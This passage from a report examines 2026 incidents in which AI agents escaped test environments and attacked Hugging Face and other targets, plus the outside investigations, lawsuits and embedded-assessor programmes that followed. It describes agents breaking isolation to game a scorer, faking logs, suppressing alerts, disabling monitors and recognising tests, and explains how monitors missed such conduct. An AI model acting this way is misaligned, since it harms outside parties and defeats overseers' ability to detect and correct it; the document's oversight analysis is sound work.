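The most important correction was about the models' motives. In July Anthropic had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe their targets were simulated. It has since withdrawn that explanation as too strong, because it rested only on what Claude had said it believed. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 had considerable evidence that it was on the real internet. When Anthropic replayed parts of that run with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model was more willing to admit possible harm but mostly carried on,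 stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

### What METR could and could not examine

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: two METR employees, one of them Ajeya Cotra, and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out on the same day as OpenAI's. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, talked to nine of its researchers in some depth, and used about $400,000 worth of free model access.

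OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR objected that the set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied a much broader one, bringing the total to about 1,300, including the agents' private reasoning. METR also received more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. It traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them, and estimated that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. This was a good way to check a company's selection, and it required the message board data as well as the transcripts.

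METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board, about 700 of which joined the attack. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on the internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly took part. They identified the attack as outside their task but joined to help the other agents.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks. According to OpenAI, the test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Within hours of starting the board, they had worked out how to produce the right answers, but they held back because they thought the scorer would check how they got them. OpenAI had never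 set up such a check, so the answers would have passed.

OpenAI gives a simpler motive in its own report, saying that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". If OpenAI is right, hiding the solutions better would help, but it would do little about agents that want to deceive the scorer.

The two reports also seem to conflict about whether tampering affected the records of what agents did. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its set, in which agents had faked part of the record of their own actions. The two statements may refer to different logs, and METR saw only small, obvious experiments in tampering. But METR could not rule out subtler tampering, so even a complete set of transcripts may not be a fully reliable record of what a model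 did.

METR had to rely on AI agents for most of the reading, and it sometimes took a while to catch their mistakes. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. METR did not notice them lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed. It also could not question the research model, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access to it.

The scope of METR's review is its biggest limitation for checking whether OpenAI's test systems were isolated. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. They excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the security breach, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. They also excluded the message boards in training since May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of why the isolation failed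 and who knew.

METR had called for broader investigations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wanted outsiders to trace such behaviour back to training and judge whether a company's remedies would work, which it said could take weeks or months. Its agreement with Anthropic is closer to this, giving METR an initial eight weeks, transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and interviews with employees who may share confidential information.

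OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from METR's report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR also admits that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its drafting decisions. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have access like that of the American agency that investigates plane crashes, by law if necessary. The comparison is fair, since crash investigators examine whether the safety equipment worked.

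### An honest error or a misleading statement

A false claim that a test system was isolated is an honest error if the people making it reasonably believe it, but misleading if they know it is false or know enough to doubt it and don't say so. Outsiders can't tell which it is by reading the claim or testing the public product.

Anthropic seems to have made an honest error when it told Claude that it had no internet access. The company gained nothing from having its models attack strangers, and it stopped the tests on the day it found signs of a connection. But this judgement relies on Anthropic's own account. If an engineer had warned in a March email that the machines were online, the error would no longer look honest, and nobody outside the two companies could know whether such an email exists.

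OpenAI's case is harder because different people knew different things. The staff who handled the alert on 27 June knew that agents were using the store as a message board and to move through the network. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not realize how significant the message board was, even after the outage in July. If a spokesperson had told a journalist on 1 July that the tests were isolated, the spokesperson might have been sincere even though OpenAI's own incident log contradicted the statement. To decide whether the company had misled anyone, an investigator would need to know who had read the log and who had approved the statement.

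In its first public account, OpenAI said its security team had found the unusual activity internally but, as Smith notes in *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face*, did not say when. Reuters reported that OpenAI had connected its agent to the attack only several days after it happened. OpenAI replied that the story contained "several inaccuracies", without identifying them. The dates it published in August support Reuters on the timing, since the attack ended on 13 July and OpenAI made the connection on 20 July. Reuters may have got other details wrong. Because the first account gave no date, readers in July could reasonably have concluded that OpenAI had caught the problem sooner than it did.

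### California's suit and OpenAI's response

The California Attorney General's Office alleges in its 16 November suit that OpenAI assured the public it ran such tests under strict control and with constant oversight. The office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped. If OpenAI missed the signs, it was careless, but if it ignored them, its assurances would be much harder to defend. The state has not yet had to choose between the two allegations, and OpenAI's internal messages would be the best evidence for either.

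The complaint and OpenAI's report also differ on which company informed the other. The state writes that, by OpenAI's own account, OpenAI learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its August report, OpenAI says that an internal alert on 19 July led it to discover its connection to the attack, and that it then informed Hugging Face. In both versions, Hugging Face, which had announced the incident on 16 July, knew of the attack before OpenAI knew it was involved. The time stamps on the companies' messages should show which company contacted the other first.

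The suit also made public a figure that outsiders could not have calculated. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta called the break-in one of "80 known incidents". Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news report, says the complaint attributes the figure to OpenAI, which allegedly told the state that it had lost control of agents "over 80 times" during testing. Without a definition of losing control, the figure could include anything from a blocked attempt to a serious attack. A list of incidents with their dates and outcomes would be far more useful.

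Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to an "extensive and transparent effort" since July, including technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a framework for recognising when agents depart from instructions.

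Anthropic's incidents partly support the first point, though its models went through an open connection and did not have to break out. But other companies having the same problem doesn't show that OpenAI's assurances were true. The second point is also only partly right. OpenAI's technical report is unusually detailed, and without its table of events outsiders would not know how early the warnings began. The independent report, however, did not cover the safeguards at issue in the suit.

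Other states have asked for records too. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena in August, and 15 states have jointly demanded answers, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Critics' claims also need checking, since the Pennsylvania statement says OpenAI "released" the model in July, which is wrong if OpenAI's and METR's accounts are right.

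### Which of the changes outsiders can check

Both companies say they have tightened their test systems, and these statements are new mitigation claims.

| Company and change | What anyone can check | What would need inside access |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: removed the package store from the test environment and restricted other routes out | Almost nothing, unless another victim comes forward | Whether an assessor's own attempts to get out fail |
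| OpenAI: reported the store's flaws to its maker | Public security notices and updates | Whether OpenAI reported every flaw it knew of |
| OpenAI: monitors models' reasoning, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a warning sign | Nothing | Alert records and unannounced drills |
| Anthropic: newer models attack outsiders less often in a replica of the Mythos 5 incident | Similar tasks on models that are on sale | The same tests, and the models' internal signals |
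| Anthropic: outside partners must meet new requirements before testing unreleased models without cyber safeguards | Whether partners confirm that the requirements exist | Contracts and inspections |

The fourth change is the easiest to test. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs of the replica, and Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. Anthropic has published the transcript of the original incident, so researchers can build their own replica. They should use a sealed environment, because a 30% rate is still alarming. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that they were in a simulation, which was true in these runs, so Anthropic is cautious about the result.

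OpenAI's claims about monitoring are much harder to assess. It says its current system would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. But OpenAI tuned its searches with hindsight, and only it can repeat the test. When Anthropic ran a similar test on its new monitors of models' reasoning, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the targets as simulated. Boone also reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

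A quicker alert would not have been enough in June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the monitoring tool raised an alert but on-call staff let the test continue. The more important change is therefore OpenAI's new rule that staff should pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false. An outside assessor could check whether staff follow the rule by asking for every alert since August, with the time and reason for each decision.

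An assessor would need at least two methods to check isolation itself. The simplest is to run a harmless program on the test machines that tries to contact a server the assessor controls. This would probably have exposed Anthropic's problem in minutes, because its machines were connected to the internet. It would have missed OpenAI's problem, because OpenAI's network blocked direct connections and the agents got out through an unknown flaw.

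The other method, reading a random sample of transcripts, would have had the opposite results. Anthropic's first search found six runs with break-ins among 141,006, so a sample of 1,000 would have had only about a 4% chance of including one. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 used the message board. Even if there were 100,000 agents, a sample of 300 would have had a 97% chance of including at least one that used the board. In OpenAI's case, an assessor could have seen the problem before the attack began if OpenAI had handed over the transcripts while the test was running.

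## OpenAI's embedded assessors and the dispute over their access

On 12 September 2026, two and a half weeks after OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, according to NPR. Anthropic had just made a similar promise, which led to its agreement with METR.

Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them more loosely to working with external auditors or evaluators. A company could arguably meet that commitment by giving an outsider a few weeks with a finished model. OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November and presented it as meeting the Accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds that plausible but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's much stronger promise and appears to be retreating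 from it.

"Employee-like" is vague, since a new engineer and a head of safety see very different things. But most employees can message any colleague and read much of what other teams write, and OpenAI's assessors can't freely do either.

OpenAI had partly signalled its approach on 22 September, when it published four areas that it wants outside assessors to test and seven principles for their work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, notes that the principles include time for the company to fix a problem before the finding is published. This delay is reasonable if an assessor has found a way to disable a monitor, because publishing the method would help attackers. It is less reasonable if the assessor has found that a monitor was off for a month, since the delay would then mainly protect the company's reputation.

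### The four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research specialises in testing for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Transluce is a non-profit research lab that studies AI behaviour and builds tools for examining it. Goodfire, an interpretability company, tries to work out what is happening inside a model. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most complete public account of any of the agreements.

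| Assessor | Question | Length and payment | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would safeguards detect it? | Six people for four months; payment unclear | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour and some researchers | Two public reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
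| METR | How did a model misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did existing tests and monitors miss? | Length unclear. METR's general policy is to take no payment for risk assessments | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI has redacted confidential information |
| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour? | Six weeks from early December. No payment, but OpenAI covers computing and equipment | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected internal tests, many transcripts and safety case documents | A report, but with no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
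| Goodfire | What do a model's internals show about problems in training? | Unclear | Model internals, which Goodfire analyses on its own platform | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some lessons made public |

Goodfire's work is the least like an audit. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety, and Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a firm that might later sell itself to OpenAI has a reason not to embarrass OpenAI. Goodfire's work could well make OpenAI's models safer, but customers should not treat it as a check on what OpenAI tells them.

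METR has more freedom and may set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only for one run, chosen by OpenAI, of reinforcement learning, which is training that makes high-scoring behaviour more common. METR's summer investigation of the break-in excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May. The new assessment could fill part of that gap if the chosen run includes those boards. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, which METR tested for weaknesses in an earlier exercise.

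Some of this access is older than the programme. OpenAI says in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) that METR and Apollo have been able to read its models' reasoning in evaluations since GPT-5. The programme mainly adds access to checkpoints, training data and monitoring records. OpenAI left open, in a footnote to the playbook, how outsiders should evaluate claims about misalignment. All four assessors are now working on such claims, so they are partly inventing the method as they go. This lends some support to OpenAI's statement to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet.

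### What the assessors may publish, and whom they may talk to

OpenAI sees each report before publication and can ask for redactions. It may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. This limit is useful but hard to enforce, because an unfavourable finding about training will usually contain confidential information. Transluce's agreement covers intellectual property "and other non-public information", which could describe almost everything an assessor learns inside the company.

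Transluce can at least take a disagreement to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also go directly to the committee, which will receive the complete, unredacted findings. The committee's members will therefore know what the public version leaves out. They are outside the management but belong to the same organisation.

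The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a more serious restriction. OpenAI never released the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had failed to detect deception in a similar model, it could tell the committee but not Hugging Face or the public.

A separate rule covers what employees say. For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that a monitor was off for a week in October. Apollo can publish this if it establishes the fact independently, such as from the monitor's logs, or if OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, but it may not publish what the engineer said.

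This rule, called attestation, sensibly guards against publishing an employee's mistake or casual remark as a finding. But auditors interview people largely to learn what the records leave out, and those facts are the hardest to establish another way. When auditors request attestation, OpenAI also learns that somebody has talked about the subject. With a short list of approved contacts, managers may be able to guess who it was.

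Apollo has a list of OpenAI employees its assessors can talk to. NPR reports that if employees who are not on the list approach the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Those employees therefore can't confidentially raise worries about a safeguard with Apollo. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, which addresses the complaint that Apollo has too few contacts but not the one about confidentiality. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees at all.

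Von Arx also said that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. The messages would show what employees told each other without an assessor present, and when. In June, for example, on-call staff received an alert about the escaping agents and let the test continue. An assessor could learn much more from the messages around a decision like that than from a summary written afterwards. OpenAI has legitimate reasons not to share everything, since Slack probably also holds legal advice, personal matters and business plans. It could still give assessors access to the channels where staff handle safety alerts.

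The best term is Transluce's right to describe the limits on its access publicly, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency". Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Readers will then know when OpenAI withheld a file, though not what was in it. Transluce has already used this right to say that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's.

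Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, has defended the depth of the programme, writing that assessors are getting access to some of the most sensitive tools and models that OpenAI's researchers use. This is consistent with the table, but it does not answer the criticism, because an assessor with deep access to a few things can still be unable to find out whether they are the right things to examine.

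### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Whether employees will speak openly to assessors also depends on why they think OpenAI dismissed three of their colleagues. On 1 October, *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material* (Riley, 2026) reported the first accounts of the dismissals. On 9 October, OpenAI confirmed them, citing a "breach of trust", and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) names the researchers as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

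The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face break-in. According to the Associated Press, Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and answered that talking to METR was the job. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes the letter that the three published and OpenAI's replies in an internal memo and a public statement. The three wrote in their letter that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged people from disagreeing openly about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

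Both accounts could be largely true. Someone whose job is to inform an evaluator can still send material that the company has not agreed to share, and a company that cannot enforce confidentiality would be foolish to let assessors in. Alternatively, OpenAI may have applied a vague rule harshly to people who had helped outsiders reach an embarrassing conclusion. An outsider would need the text of the policy and the messages in question to decide between these explanations. METR presumably received some of those messages, but it may not be free to discuss them under its agreement with OpenAI.

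The effect on other employees does not depend much on who is right. If someone whose role included talking to METR could lose that role over how they did it, a cautious engineer will tell Apollo as little as possible. California's SB 53 protects staff who report certain dangers to the attorney general, but it probably doesn't protect staff who speak frankly with a private assessor. OpenAI could reduce the damage by telling staff in writing which subjects they may discuss with assessors and promising not to discipline anyone for an honest answer within those limits.

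Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that the dismissals show the danger of self-policing. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and so is not a neutral observer, but the argument holds even if OpenAI's account is accurate. OpenAI wrote the policy, investigated the alleged breach and decided the penalty, and the dismissed staff had been helping outsiders investigate the company.

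### Apollo's four claims

Of the four pilots, Apollo's comes closest to verification as opposed to general research, because it starts from specific claims. Apollo uses "subversion" to mean a model's attempts to undermine the methods its developers use to align or control it, or to align or control its successors. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence if it is to continue safely. OpenAI's announcement gives them in slightly different words:

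1. Training did not incentivise subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) do not elicit subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

In Apollo's original wording, the claim about evaluations was that the model does not have a propensity for subversion. OpenAI's version gives only the test results. This makes it easier to verify but less reassuring, since a model might pass every test and still have the propensity.

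To check whether training rewarded subversion, Apollo needs the training tasks, the scoring rules and examples of high-scoring attempts. For example, a coding task might give full marks for a working program, and an agent might produce one by disabling a monitor that had stopped it from looking up the answer. If the scorer does not penalise this, training will unintentionally make it more common. Apollo has reason to look for such cases because its earlier joint work with OpenAI, cited in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), showed that during reinforcement learning models can increasingly favour what the grader rewards over what users ask for.

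OpenAI promised Apollo the right kinds of evidence for this: relevant training data, selected checkpoints and records of interventions in training. But the amount of evidence matters as much as the kind. Suppose a model trains on 200 kinds of task and ten of them reward subversion. If Apollo examines 20 kinds chosen at random, it has about a 66% chance of including at least one of the ten. A clean result is much weaker evidence if OpenAI chose the 20, and if they all come from a single part of the training, it reveals little about the other parts.

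The announced access best suits the claim about evaluations. Apollo needs released and unreleased models, the freedom to write its own tests and enough computing power to run them, all of which OpenAI promised. Good behaviour is still difficult to interpret. OpenAI's May document describes a test in which Apollo led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might get its release blocked or make OpenAI remove some of its knowledge. The model answered correctly anyway, which is reassuring, but Apollo found at least moderate signs that it recognised an alignment test in 52% of the samples, against none of the comparison samples. Checkpoints could help, because an earlier version may be worse at recognising tests, and Apollo could check whether it behaved differently.

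The announced access is much weaker for checking claims about internal use. Apollo would need to know every place where OpenAI runs the model, which of those places keep logs, and what the logs contain. For the first stage, OpenAI promised access to its monitoring systems and "flagged behaviors". Because the claim is about everything the models did, not only what the monitors caught, Apollo would also need a random sample of unflagged transcripts.

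Even if Apollo searched a million randomly chosen transcripts with a method that catches half of all attempts, and found none, the rule of three would still allow for up to about six attempts per million transcripts, or about 600 at a company with 100 million internal transcripts. Apollo could honestly report that limit, but not that no attempt ever happened.

OpenAI could not make this claim about all its models. In July, its agents attacked the company's own systems, and in later cases agents disabled monitoring. These incidents seem at least partly to fit Apollo's definition of subversion, whatever the agents' motives. The claim can therefore only be about a particular model over a particular period, and the report should name both.

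The claim that subversive reasoning would be detectable is the easiest to test by experiment. Apollo could plant transcripts containing such reasoning among ordinary ones and count how many the monitors catch. If they caught all of 50 planted transcripts, the true miss rate could still be about 6%, so several hundred would be better. The planted reasoning also has to be realistic. Anthropic's monitors missed the company's most serious incident because the model had reasoned that its targets were simulated, and a test using only openly malicious plans would not have revealed that weakness. METR also raised the possibility in 2025 that a model might act without writing down any reasoning. To investigate that, Apollo would have to study the model's behaviour and internals as well as its text, and Goodfire's methods may be more suitable for this.

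### The dispute in December

Within three weeks of the announcement, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed publicly about how much access Apollo would get. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He added that OpenAI was disappointed at an attempt to influence its decision while the two sides were still talking.

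OpenAI's defence depends mainly on the word "initial". The announcement gives this some support, because Apollo's work has two stages and OpenAI described the access only for the first. Starting with one part of training would be a sensible test of the arrangements if the rest were sure to follow. But the first-stage list already included unreleased models, monitoring systems and flagged behaviours, which are hard to fit into one part of one model's training. Meinke's complaint was also about the full scope, not the starting point.

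If the agreement has a written scope, that should settle most of the dispute. Apollo might be able to publish the relevant passage under its right to explain its conditions, and OpenAI could publish it at any time. OpenAI could also help by giving a date by which Apollo would get access to internal use and monitoring. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told Axios that the company had "walked the walk" on safety, which does not address the disagreement.

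Nightingale sided with Apollo, writing in a memo that the access was less than OpenAI had announced and "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". Nightingale is not one of the assessors, so it was judging the reported terms, and its memo is not independent evidence of what Apollo received. If Meinke's description is accurate, the judgement seems right for at least two of the claims. Records of one part of one model's training are not enough to establish how models behaved in internal use, and testing monitors in one setting leaves the other settings unchecked. The claim about training could be assessed only for the part the records cover.

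EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the terms it accepted for the pilot did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. The dispute is therefore about whether OpenAI is offering even less than those terms. Talks were continuing as of 5 December, and neither side had announced that the pilot would end.

Apollo could raise this complaint openly only because it had the right to describe its limits. Without that right, an assessor would have to choose between doing a weak assessment and leaving without explanation. But Chen's reaction suggests that an assessor that wants to be invited back will think carefully before using the right, especially during a negotiation.

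### Why embed assessors, and why permission is a weak basis for oversight

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this kind of work. Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a model's final checkpoint shortly before release. Apollo relays three objections to relying on such late tests.

Some of the most serious risks arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. For example, a misaligned model might tamper with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the procedures around the model, such as whether monitors cover every use and how staff respond to alarms. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

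The Hugging Face break-in closely fits the first two objections. The problem began during training, and the model mainly responsible was never released to the public, so it would never have had a pre-release test. Testing a model also could not have revealed that staff would let the run continue after an alert. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to do embedded work, but the events support the argument.

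An embedded assessor might not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI's own staff saw early signs and misjudged them, and an assessor might have made the same mistake. The advantage is that a second set of people would have been there with a different job, no deadline for the model, and a right to tell the board or the public that something was wrong.

That advantage depends on OpenAI's consent. OpenAI decides whom to admit, what they see and whether to extend their stay, and it must approve each of Transluce's staff members. The December dispute suggests that a company can weaken an assessment by reading the agreed scope narrowly, even without withdrawing access. The assessor has no judge or regulator to appeal to. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little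 influence on real decisions. The announced terms do not oblige OpenAI to delay a model because of an assessor's findings.

This would matter less if the programme only added to public oversight. Faisal reports that OpenAI has resisted government-led oversight, arguing that the government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate the most advanced models, and has pointed to third parties such as Apollo as the alternative. The point about capacity has some force, since few specialists can do this work and many of them work for the organisations in the table.

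But a law could require access without making the government do all the testing. The EU's AI Act does this by letting the European Commission appoint independent experts. The same six people from Apollo could do the same work under such an appointment, but OpenAI could not set the scope alone. A regulator may, however, be slow, keep the results secret, or lose interest after an election.

Voluntary pilots are still worth having while no American law requires anything better, and they can teach regulators which records are useful and which terms cause problems. Mowshowitz notes that nobody forced OpenAI to let these organisations in, and that all of them are credible. Transluce itself writes that embedded assessments cannot replace other forms of public transparency and oversight. Its six-week assessment should end in mid-January 2027. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a broader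 one early that year, but they have not settled the details.
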